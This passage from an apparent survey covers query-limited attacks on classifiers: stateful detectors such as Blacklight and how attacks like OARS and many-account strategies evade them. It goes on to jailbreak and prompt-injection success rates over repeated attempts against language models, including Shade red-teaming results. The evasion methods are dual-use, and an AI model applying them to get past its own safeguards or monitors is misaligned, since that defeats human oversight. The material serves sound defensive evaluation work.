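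*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) extends the counting argument behind Theorem 1 to attacks on language models. Theorem 1 counts each yes-or-no answer as a full bit, whereas the 2025 paper divides the information an attacker needs by the information each reply leaks. Suppose the attacker wants to identify one of about a million equally likely secrets and may be wrong 10% of the time. By Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, they need about 17 bits. That takes at least 17 queries if each reply leaks one bit, and at least 170 if each leaks a tenth of a bit.

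The same reasoning gives a stronger bound for the random cap against attackers who query only random points on the sphere that has the cap. Each query has a 1% chance of finding an error, so its answer carries at most 0.08 bits, and these attackers need at least 12 times as many queries as Theorem 1 guarantees. The stronger bound doesn't apply to attackers who choose their queries. Once they have found an error, they can query points near the edge of the cap, where either label is about equally likely and an answer can reveal close to a full bit.

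## From 2019: Defences that detect, limit or mislead queries

A lower bound on queries protects a classifier only if something stops the attacker from making that many, and a simple cap on each account's queries rarely does. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) reported in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* that Google's image service then allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute. One of the attacks they tested needed 14,720 queries on average, which would take about eight minutes at that rate. Defenders have therefore tried to recognise an attacker's queries, or to make each answer less useful.

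### Flagging queries that look alike

Most query attacks take many small steps, so they send long runs of nearly identical images, which ordinary users seldom do. Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed a detector that stores each account's recent queries and flags a new query that is too similar to them. Researchers call such a detector stateful because its output for a query depends on earlier ones.

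A neural network first turns each image into 256 numbers, so that an image and a slightly rotated copy get similar numbers. The detector then finds the 50 stored queries nearest to the new one and averages their distances from it. If the average is below a threshold, the provider closes the account. Chen, Carlini and Wagner set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if someone submitted them all in random order.

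They tested it with targeted, label-only attacks at ε = 0.05. Boundary Attack took 14,720 queries on average and set off 288 alarms, so the attacker would have needed about 288 accounts to fool the classifier on one image. The label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues took 325,200 queries and set off 6,377 alarms. Both attacks set off one alarm every 51 queries. The rule can't raise alarms more often than that, because it needs 50 stored queries before it can check the next one.

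Chen, Carlini and Wagner then attacked their own detector by altering each image before sending it, so that the queries looked less alike. The best version, which used a neural network to make the alterations, set off 97 alarms in 13,400 queries, down from 6,377 alarms, but it succeeded on 76% of images instead of all of them. Most of the reduction in alarms came from settings that cut the number of queries by a factor of 24. Altering the images lengthened the interval between alarms from 51 queries to 138.

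They also estimated the cost of avoiding every alarm on a single account. If the detector stored the last 10,000 queries, the attacker would need about 970,000 queries per image. At Google's prices at the time, those queries would have cost about $1,500, compared with $20 without the detector.

The detector protects only particular images. An attacker who would accept any error could submit ordinary photographs and expect a wrong label after about 13, since the classifier was 92% accurate.

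### Attackers with many accounts

Whether 97 accounts are a serious obstacle depends on what an account costs. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) assume that attackers can always get another account. Their detector therefore rejects suspicious queries instead of closing accounts, and it compares each query with earlier queries from all users. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) argues that a detector for language models also has to cover all users' traffic, because an attacker can spread one attack over many accounts.

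Blacklight rounds the pixel values coarsely, takes every run of 20 or 50 consecutive values, and hashes each run together with a secret number. It keeps 50 of the hashes as the image's fingerprint. If more than 25 of them match the fingerprint of any earlier query, Blacklight rejects the new one. Changing a few pixels affects only the runs that contain them, so near-copies share most of their hashes.

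With this rule, Blacklight flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images. It detected most attacks after 2 to 7 queries, and Boundary Attack after 19 to 48. When Blacklight rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, the 2019 detector flagged fewer than 2% of an attack's queries because it cleared its memory after each alarm. Attackers who continued from new accounts succeeded against it on 78% to 100% of images.

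These results are compatible with the earlier ones because they rest on different assumptions about what accounts cost. Chen, Carlini and Wagner count the cost of a new account each time the attacker is detected, while Li, Shan and colleagues treat accounts as free. The first assumption is closer to the truth for a provider that asks for a credit card, and the second for one that asks only for an email address.

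Blacklight also clears its memory, for example once a day. An attacker could stop at each rejection and wait for the next reset, but even the fastest attack tested would then take about three years.

The penalty for an alarm also matters to ordinary users. If each harmless query has a 0.1% chance of setting off an alarm, a customer who sends 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of setting off at least one. Closing the customer's account would do much more harm than withholding one answer.

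*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* reports that false alarms are also more common when harmless images resemble one another, as stills from a security camera do. In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this on frames from videos of faces. Blacklight flagged 31.68% of the frames, and a similar detector called PIHA flagged 23.66%. The usual false-alarm rate of 0.1% comes from collections of unrelated photographs.

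### What the alarms give away

An attacker learns something about the detector from every rejection. Chen, Carlini and Wagner estimated that closing an account would reveal at most about 5.6 bits about their detector, too little to help the attacker much. Blacklight reveals more, because the attacker learns whether it rejected each query.

An adaptive attack called OARS uses these rejections to find how similar two queries can be before the detector reacts. Li, Zhang and colleagues tried six attacks against Blacklight and PIHA. None succeeded in its original form, but with OARS the average success rate was 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA.

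Blacklight's designers had themselves tested it against adaptive attacks that added noise to the queries or shifted and rotated them. The detector raised an alarm during every successful attack. But those attacks didn't use the rejections to learn how similar queries could be without being flagged, and one alarm doesn't stop an attacker who has more accounts.

Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore look at whole groups of queries. Their detector links each new query to the most similar earlier one, if the two are similar enough, and adds up the similarities within each linked group. An attack produces a large group with an unusually high total, even if no two of its queries are similar enough to trigger Blacklight. A small neural network then checks the shape of the suspicious groups to filter out false alarms.

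On average, this method flagged 96% of the queries in ordinary attacks and 0.04% of harmless queries. The false-alarm rate for the video frames was 0.23%. OARS succeeded only 4.08% of the time, but it was built to get around detectors that compare individual queries. An attack designed with the linked groups in mind might do better.

The new detector is also slower, taking about 20 queries to detect an attack, while Blacklight and PIHA take about 5. On CIFAR-10, two of the OARS attacks still succeeded on 18% and 20% of images, because some images took fewer than ten queries. The delay effectively gives every attacker a budget of about 20 queries, which is enough to damage some classifiers, such as the ImageNet network described earlier that was trained to resist transfer attacks.

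Boundary Detection, which flags accounts that send many images close to the classifier's boundary, has a similar problem. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* notes that an attacker who has found such images is probably already close to success.

### Adding noise

A provider can instead answer every query but make the answers less reliable. In 2021, Qin and colleagues proposed adding random noise to each image before classifying it. The noise changes few labels, but it can distort the small differences between answers that an attacker uses to estimate a gradient.

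Let g be the gradient of L, the gap between the top two scores. The attacker compares L at x with L at x + μu, where u is a random direction and μ a small step. Without noise, the difference is about μ g·u, which typically has size μ‖g‖. Now suppose the provider adds independent noise of size ν to both images, in random directions v₁ and v₂. The attacker sees

L(x + μu + νv₁) − L(x + νv₂) ≈ μ g·u + ν g·(v₁ − v₂)

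The last term typically has size √2 ν‖g‖, so the noise is √2 ν/μ times as large as the signal. With μ = 0.001 and ν = 0.01, it is 14 times as large.

An attacker can reduce the noise by averaging, but this takes many queries. Averaging k comparisons shrinks the noise by a factor of √k, so bringing it down to the size of the signal takes 2(ν/μ)² comparisons, or 200 in this example. Doubling the noise raises that to 800. The attacker could also take larger steps. With μ = 0.05, the noise is 0.28 times the signal, but L may curve too much over that distance for the estimated slope to be accurate.

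This suggests that noise should work better against attacks that measure slopes than against those that make large changes. Javeri and colleagues found this pattern on CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.05 and a budget of 1,000 queries. Noise of 0.01 reduced the success rate of Bandits, which estimates gradients, from 98.03% to 41.47%, and that of Square Attack, whose changes can be as large as 0.1, from 99.38% to 80.52%.

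Noise also causes errors on ordinary images. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) tested ImageNet photographs that WideResNet classified correctly without noise. Noise of 0.01 caused it to misclassify 2.6% of them, and noise of 0.02 caused it to misclassify 4.2%. These figures overstate the loss of accuracy because the sample left out photographs that the network already misclassified, and noise can sometimes correct such errors. On random samples, Javeri and colleagues found that noise of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on ImageNet and by 1 point on CIFAR-10.

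In 2024, Hung-Quang and colleagues proposed adding noise to the values a network computes internally, instead of to the image. The same reasoning applies, but the noise must be large compared with the change that the attacker's step causes in those values. The defender could look for a layer where noise spoils the attacker's comparisons but rarely changes the label.

### Scores that mislead

Noise makes the attacker's measurements uncertain, but on average they still indicate the right direction. Some defences try to mislead the attacker about that direction.

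In 2022, a defence called AAA misled attackers by reversing small changes in the score. When an attacker makes a change that lowers L, AAA returns scores that show L rising within certain intervals, so the attacker discards a useful change. The label stays the same. AAA has a linear version, which reverses every small change, and a sine version, which reverses only some.

Fu, Guo and Luo showed that an attacker can account for this by sometimes treating apparent setbacks as progress. They ran the standard Square Attack and three adaptive versions on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with ε = 0.05 and 2,500 queries per image. The table gives WideResNet's accuracy under attack on photographs it had originally classified correctly. The last column gives the lowest of the four results for each defence.

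| Defence | No attack | Standard attack | Lowest of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Noise of 0.01 | 97.4% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Noise of 0.02 | 95.8% | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| AAA, sine version | 100% | 52.4% | 36.8% |
| AAA, linear version | 100% | 73.4% | 22.2% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 100% | 72.3% | 60.9% |

The linear version of AAA is the worst defence in the table under the adaptive attacks, although it looks like the best under the standard attack.

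Dashed Line Defense, which Fu, Guo and Luo published in February 2026, tries to mislead attackers whichever way they read the scores. It divides the possible values of L into intervals of length τ. Within each interval, the reported value jumps back and forth between a line that rises with the true value and one that falls. In the interval from 0 to 6, with their settings, the two lines are

rising: 1.8 + 0.7L

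falling: 1.8 − 0.3L

Suppose the true gap is 4.0 and the defence uses the falling line, so it reports 0.6. The attacker then finds an image with a true gap of 2.8, which is closer to being misclassified. Depending on which line it uses, the defence reports 0.96 or 3.76 for this image. Both look worse than 0.6, so the attacker rejects the better image.

Fu and colleagues proved a limit on attackers who accept only apparent improvements. It covers a version of the defence that chooses the rising line at random with probability p. If the true gap starts at τ or more and no step changes it by more than s, the attacker succeeds with a probability of at most

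p^⌊(τ − s)/s⌋

even with unlimited queries. With p = 1/2, τ = 6 and s = 0.5, this is 1 in 2,048. With s = 2, it is 1 in 4. The theorem covers only this way of searching, so it is not a lower bound on query complexity. In the experiment, the standard attack fooled the defended WideResNet on almost 28% of images, probably because many of its steps were large or the gap started below τ.

The most successful adaptive attack on Dashed Line Defense, which sometimes kept a change that seemed to make the attack worse, reduced accuracy to 60.9%. But it only reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 58.1%, whereas the standard attack reduced it to 1.6%. The adaptive attack was weak with or without the defence, and a better one might reduce the defended network's accuracy well below 60.9%.

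### Gradient confusion

Javeri and colleagues published a related defence in October 2026. For each query, their wrapper uses the network's gradient to change the reported probabilities so that an attacker's estimate points away from the true direction. It keeps the top label and limits the total change to the probabilities.

| Attack, with 1,000 queries | Dataset and network | Undefended | Gradient confusion |
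|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits, straight-line distance | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.68% | 0.94% |
| SignHunter | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 98.97% | 14.53% |
| Square Attack, largest pixel change | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 99.38% | 30.71% |
| Square Attack, largest pixel change | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 97.90% | 33.83% |

The wrapper slows attackers but usually doesn't send them in the wrong direction. If the reported gradient is at an angle θ to the true one, a small step in a random direction gets the wrong verdict with probability θ/180°. During Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle was mostly between 25° and 28°, which corresponds to about 15% wrong verdicts. On ImageNet, many angles were near 50°, which corresponds to 28%. As long as the angle is below 90°, more verdicts are right than wrong, so an attacker with more than 1,000 queries would probably do better than the table suggests.

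The adaptive tests were not very demanding. One averaged ten answers to the same query, which helps against random noise but not against a wrapper that always gives the same answer. It succeeded on 24.04% of ImageNet images. The other, which reversed direction when progress stalled, succeeded on 30.12%. Both did worse than the plain Square Attack, which succeeded on 33.83% against the same network. AAA was a better defence than gradient confusion against the plain attack, which succeeded on 26.74% of images, but a worse one against the reversing attack, which succeeded on 40.53%.

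Gradient confusion made the probabilities less informative without reducing accuracy. On ImageNet, the changes to the probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, enough to turn a reported confidence of 90% into 61% and move the other 29 percentage points to wrong labels. Noise of 0.01 on the input caused an average change of 0.11. The wrapper adds about 15% to the computing time.

Dashed Line Defense and gradient confusion change a model's scores but not its labels, so no setting of either defence affects an attacker who uses only labels. At best, they raise query complexity to that of the best label-only attack. A provider could get the same protection by returning only labels, so these defences are worth having only if customers need scores and can tolerate distorted ones.

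### When only some queries raise an alarm

So far every query has counted the same, but many classifiers exist to block something, such as malware or sexual images. An attacker who tries to get a forbidden image past one may lose an account after a few blocked uploads, while thousands of permitted uploads attract no attention. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore count the blocked queries separately. They call these "flagged", and give the cost of an attack as

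cost = c₀ · Q_total + c_flagged · Q_flagged

where c₀ is the cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one.

In ImageNet tests that treated the original label as forbidden content, between 50% and 84% of the queries made by label-only attacks were flagged. To reach a median change of 8/255 per pixel value, RayS needed 328 queries, of which 244 were flagged, and HopSkipJump needed 3,591, of which 1,789 were flagged.

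Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several attacks so that fewer queries are flagged, though the attacks need more queries overall. Against a commercial detector of sexual images, the original RayS attack needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, to reach a median change of 32/255, which people can see. The redesigned version needed 311 queries, 79 of them flagged. If an unflagged query costs c₀, the redesigned version costs less overall whenever a flagged query costs at least 0.93 c₀ more, which is almost always the case.

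For attacks that limit the straight-line distance, trading more total queries for fewer flagged ones is much less favourable. One version of HopSkipJump reduced the number of flagged queries from 953 to about 610 but raised the total from 1,752 to more than a million. That is worthwhile only if a flagged query hurts the attacker at least about 3,300 times as much as an ordinary one. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, Debenedetti and colleagues guess that the true ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000, so the trade may or may not benefit the attacker.

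*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticises attacks that minimise only alarms, since millions of unflagged queries can use more of an attacker's budget than a hundred flagged ones. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects instead that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender.

### How many accounts an attack takes

Suppose a platform blocks an account after b queries or f flagged ones, whichever comes first. If the attacker can carry on from one account to the next and spreads the queries evenly, the number of accounts they need is about

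max(Q_total / b, Q_flagged / f)

with both fractions rounded up. Debenedetti and colleagues take f = 7 from Meta's rules, under which seven violations lead to a one-day restriction. The table applies this to the two attacks on the commercial detector, with a loose and a strict limit on total queries.

| Attack | Queries | Flagged | Accounts if b = 1,000 | Accounts if b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
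| RayS | 225 | 172 | 25 | 25 |
| RayS with fewer alarms | 311 | 79 | 12 | 32 |

Under the loose limit, the attack that sets off fewer alarms needs half as many accounts as the other, but under the strict limit its extra queries mean it needs more. In either case, a patient attacker could use fewer accounts by waiting for the restrictions to expire.

An attacker with 25 accounts and ten queries per account has a total budget of 250 queries. If a provider allows ten queries per account, it can hold an attacker to 100 queries only by stopping them from getting an eleventh account.

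Attackers can also spread the queries needed to train a substitute model over many attacks. Suppose a group sends the target model 10,000 unrelated photographs from 100 accounts and trains a substitute on the answers. A detector that looks for similar images would find nothing to flag. If the group then uses the substitute to attack 2,000 images, it has used an average of five queries per image.

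A stateful detector cannot recognise the final step of such a transfer attack by comparing it with earlier attempts, because that step is a single query. Chen, Carlini and Wagner therefore combined their detector with a network trained to resist transferred examples. Their strongest transfer attack succeeded against that network 16.4% of the time, slightly above the network's 14.6% error rate on ordinary images, which the training had raised from 7.8%.

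### What a defender should report

A success rate at one query budget is hard to interpret without the conditions behind it. A defender who claims that an attack needs many queries should report:

- The query budget per account and in total, how long the detector remembers queries, and what an extra account costs. Debenedetti and colleagues recommend giving flagged and total queries separately, so that readers can put in their own prices.
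- What each answer contains. This includes rejections, since OARS learned from those alone how to avoid the detector.
- The attacker's success rate at every budget from the first query onward, with the point at which the detector usually raises its first alarm. The successes before that point are the ones the detector can't prevent.
- What ordinary users lose. Accuracy should come from a random sample, and false alarms should include harmless images that resemble one another. If the defence changes the scores, the size of the change belongs here too.
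- The best result from attackers who know the defence and have designed an attack around it. They should do at least as well as the plain attack and a label-only attack with the same budget. If they do worse, the adaptive test was too weak.

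## From 2024: Attack success by number of attempts in language models

Developers train language models such as Claude and ChatGPT to refuse some requests, like requests for help making a weapon. An attack that gets an answer anyway is called a jailbreak. Because a model usually chooses its words partly at random, an attacker can sometimes succeed just by repeating a prompt, which might get nine refusals and then a harmful answer.

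In 2024, Hughes and colleagues found that the share of requests that get a harmful answer grows predictably with the number of attempts, according to Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Some evaluators now report attack success after a stated number of attempts, which measures how often a query-bounded attacker succeeds.

### Success at k attempts

The evaluator takes a list of n requests and lets the attacker make up to k attempts at each. A judge, usually another program, decides whether each answer counts as a success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives a common definition:

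success at k = (requests with at least one success in k attempts) / n

The success rate at a given number of attempts is the share of requests that get at least one harmful answer within that many attempts. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts at each of 50 requests and gets 40 harmful answers, all to the same two requests. The success rate at 100 attempts is 2/50, or 4%, while the share of individual attempts that succeeded is 40/5,000, or 0.8%.

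*The Great Pretender* (2026) instead counts a request as a success only if all k attempts succeed, which measures how reliable an attack is. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, at least one of ten succeeds 99.9% of the time, and all ten succeed 0.1% of the time. The figures below all count a request as a success if at least one attempt succeeds.

### Independent attempts

If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, then

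success at k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1%, this reaches 63% at k = 100, although the attack itself is no better than before.

Measured attack success often rises more slowly with repeated attempts than it would if all requests were equally difficult, because some requests are harder than others. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success on a tenth of requests and no chance on the rest, the average chance per attempt is 1%, but success levels off at 10% of requests.

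*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models these differences with a Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large k, the share of requests on which all k attempts fail shrinks in proportion to k^(−α). With α = 0.1 and an average success chance of 1% per attempt, the attack succeeds on about 22% of requests within 100 attempts and 50% within 10,000.

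The simple formula is still right for an attacker who picks a new request at random for every attempt and doesn't care which one works. In the same example, this attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success after making one attempt at each of 100 requests.

Learning from refusals can make the curve rise faster than the formula predicts. An attacker who needs nine attempts to learn what the model refuses, and then succeeds on the tenth, has a success rate of 0% at one attempt and 100% at ten. Since learning and differences in difficulty have opposite effects on the curve, a curve that matches the formula doesn't prove that attempts are independent.

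### What developers have measured

Many published figures concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email. The danger is greatest for agents, models that can take actions such as running code or sending messages.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, publishes attack success rates by number of attempts in its system cards, the test reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents from the first half of 2026 and found that Anthropic showed how success grew with the number of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score, and Google and Meta did not report this growth.

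Some of these tests use a fixed list of attacks. The security company Gray Swan holds competitions in which people attack leading models, and it builds its ART benchmark and newer IPI benchmark from attacks that work on several models. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The July rows come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and the September rows come from Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

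| Model | Benchmark | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ART, late 2025 | 4.7% | 33.6% | – | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | IPI, July 2026 | 0.5% | – | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | IPI, July 2026 | 0.2% | – | 2.0% | – |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | IPI, July 2026 | 3.1% | – | 20.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | IPI, September 2026 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | – |
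| Claude Fable 5.1 | IPI, September 2026 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | – |

For Opus 4.5, the formula for independent attempts predicts an attack success rate of 38% at ten attempts, close to the measured rate. At 100 attempts it predicts 99%, but the measured rate was 63%.

In July, Gray Swan tested the Claude models without additional safeguards. In September, it left out protections specific to prompt injection but kept Anthropic's general blocking classifiers, which can pass a request to the older Opus 4.8. It tested other companies' models with whatever safeguards their public versions have. By September, it had also added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, so the two sets of results for Opus 5 aren't directly comparable.

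The number of attempts also leaves out the work of finding the attacks. Dziemian (2026) describes a related competition, designed with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI and several developers, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models, or about 21,000 per model. Every model failed at least once. A "single attempt" on a benchmark built from such a competition uses an attack that has already worked elsewhere, much like a transfer attack on an image classifier.

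### Two hundred attempts

Anthropic tests coding and computer use with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks through search and training. Shade gets 200 attempts per scenario. For the 2026 coding tests, Gray Swan trained Shade on the same scenarios with earlier models, then ran it against the new models. In the July computer-use test, Shade trained directly on the test cases. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 describes an attacker that refines its attack over the 200 attempts.

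The table gives results for models that reason before answering. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat. The last column applies the formula for independent attempts to the single-attempt rate.

| Model and card | Setting | Safeguards | Single attempts | Within 200 attempts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, late 2025 | Coding | None added | 17.7% | 70.0% | 100% |
| Opus 4.5, late 2025 | Coding | None added | 0.3% | 10.0% | 45% |
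| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Computer use | None added | 17.8% | 78.6% | 100% |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | Coding | None added | 0.56% | 32.5% | 67% |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | Coding | Probes | 0.18% | 10.0% | 30% |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | Computer use | None added | 0.54% | 7.1% | 66% |
| Opus 5, September 2026 | Coding | Blocking classifiers | 2.68% | 67.5% | 99.6% |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Coding | Blocking classifiers | 9.26% | 77.5% | 100% |
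| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Coding | Blocking classifiers and probes | 2.05% | 45.0% | 98% |

Probes inspect what an agent is about to read and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction.

Every measured rate is lower than the formula predicts. The gap is largest for Opus 5 in computer use, where about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. If all 14 scenarios had been equally hard, about nine of them would have had at least one success.

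Small differences in these rates mean little because there are so few scenarios. For Sonnet 4.5 in computer use, safeguards lowered the attack success rate from 14.2% to 9.1% for a single attempt but raised it from 85.7% to 92.9% within 200 attempts. The last two percentages are consistent with a set of 14 scenarios, in which case the increase would be one scenario.

A failure rate of zero can also be misleading. Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had no failures in computer use within 200 attempts, and Anthropic said it would develop stronger attacks. The next model, Opus 4.6, failed in 78.6% of scenarios. We can't tell from these two percentages whether the model was weaker or the attacker was stronger.

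The Opus 5 results also changed, with Shade succeeding in 13 of the 40 coding scenarios in July and 27 in September. One possible reason is that the September test passed some requests to Opus 4.8, on which 7.03% of attempts had succeeded in July. If about a third of attempts went to that model, they would account for the increase. The Sonnet 5 result was 7 of 40 both times.

The attacker also affects which model looks safer. Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 on Gray Swan's fixed list in September, but more than three times as many of Shade's coding attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 as against Opus 5.

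Anthropic calls the Shade tests deliberately permissive, because real attackers don't know the exact scenario and risk detection with each attempt. These limits are a reason to expect lower success in practice where, for example, a provider closes suspicious accounts, but a weaker reason when an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people's agents.

### Forecasting rare failures

A test may include a few thousand prompts, while a popular model answers billions a day. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to use tests that produced no failures to predict failures at a larger scale.

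The elicitation probability of a prompt is the chance that a random answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. Observing one refusal isn't enough to tell whether that chance is one in a thousand or one in a billion. But someone with access to the model's word probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer without waiting for the model to produce it.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. It indicates how dangerous the worst of n prompts is likely to be. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n,

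−log Q(n) ≈ C · n^(−c)

If the elicitation probabilities belong to a suitable family, this follows from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in random samples. The method fits C and c to the ten riskiest prompts in the test and extends the curve to larger n.

For example, suppose the elicitation probability is 10⁻⁸ for the worst prompt in 100 and 10⁻⁶ for the worst in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk in magnitude from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. Shrinking it by the same factor again gives a forecast of 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about 1 in 32,000, for the worst prompt in 10,000. Repeating the step gives about 1 in 2,400 for the worst in 100,000.

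The total risk follows from the separate probabilities. If each of n prompts gets one answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

which is the earlier formula with a different p for each prompt. This chance can be high even when no single prompt is likely to work.

To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the test prompts.

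Some forecasts were far off. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. But most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average absolute error was below 2 percentage points.

Jones and colleagues ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku that was closer to real use. They sampled answers and checked them for a keyword that a useful answer would contain. Their predictions were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any prompt would work more than half the time.

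They extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000 and assumed that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. They didn't test attackers who adapt to the model's answers. The method would also miss the kind of hidden trigger that Srivastava considers, because ordinary prompts don't reveal it.

### Differences from image classifiers

Attack curves for image classifiers assume a fixed ε, so evaluators can compare a query-bounded attacker with an unbounded one who may make the same changes. Language models have no agreed ε. An attacker may send any text, and the attack succeeds if the answer is harmful. A model that can produce every possible answer with some small probability will eventually produce a harmful one, even if the prompt is safe. The success rate with unlimited attempts is then 100%, and models differ only in how many attempts attackers need.

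A program can check whether an image classifier's label changed, but a judge has to decide whether a language model's answer is harmful, and judges differ in their standards and make mistakes. More attempts give the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge independently mistakes 0.1% of harmless answers for harmful ones, it will record a false success on about 9.5% of requests after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000, even if every answer was harmless.

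None of these tests proves a lower bound. Suppose two models both have a success rate of about 1% at 100 attempts. In one, 1% of requests succeed on the first attempt and the rest never succeed, so the rate is still 1% at 100,000 attempts. In the other, every attempt at every request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, so the rate at 100,000 attempts is 99.995%.

Willison (2026) wrote that 6,000 failed prompt injections gave no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. By the calculation Kaur applies to clean test results, 6,000 independent failures of the same kind show only that the success rate is probably below about 0.05%. At that rate, an attacker who made 100,000 attempts would succeed about 50 times.
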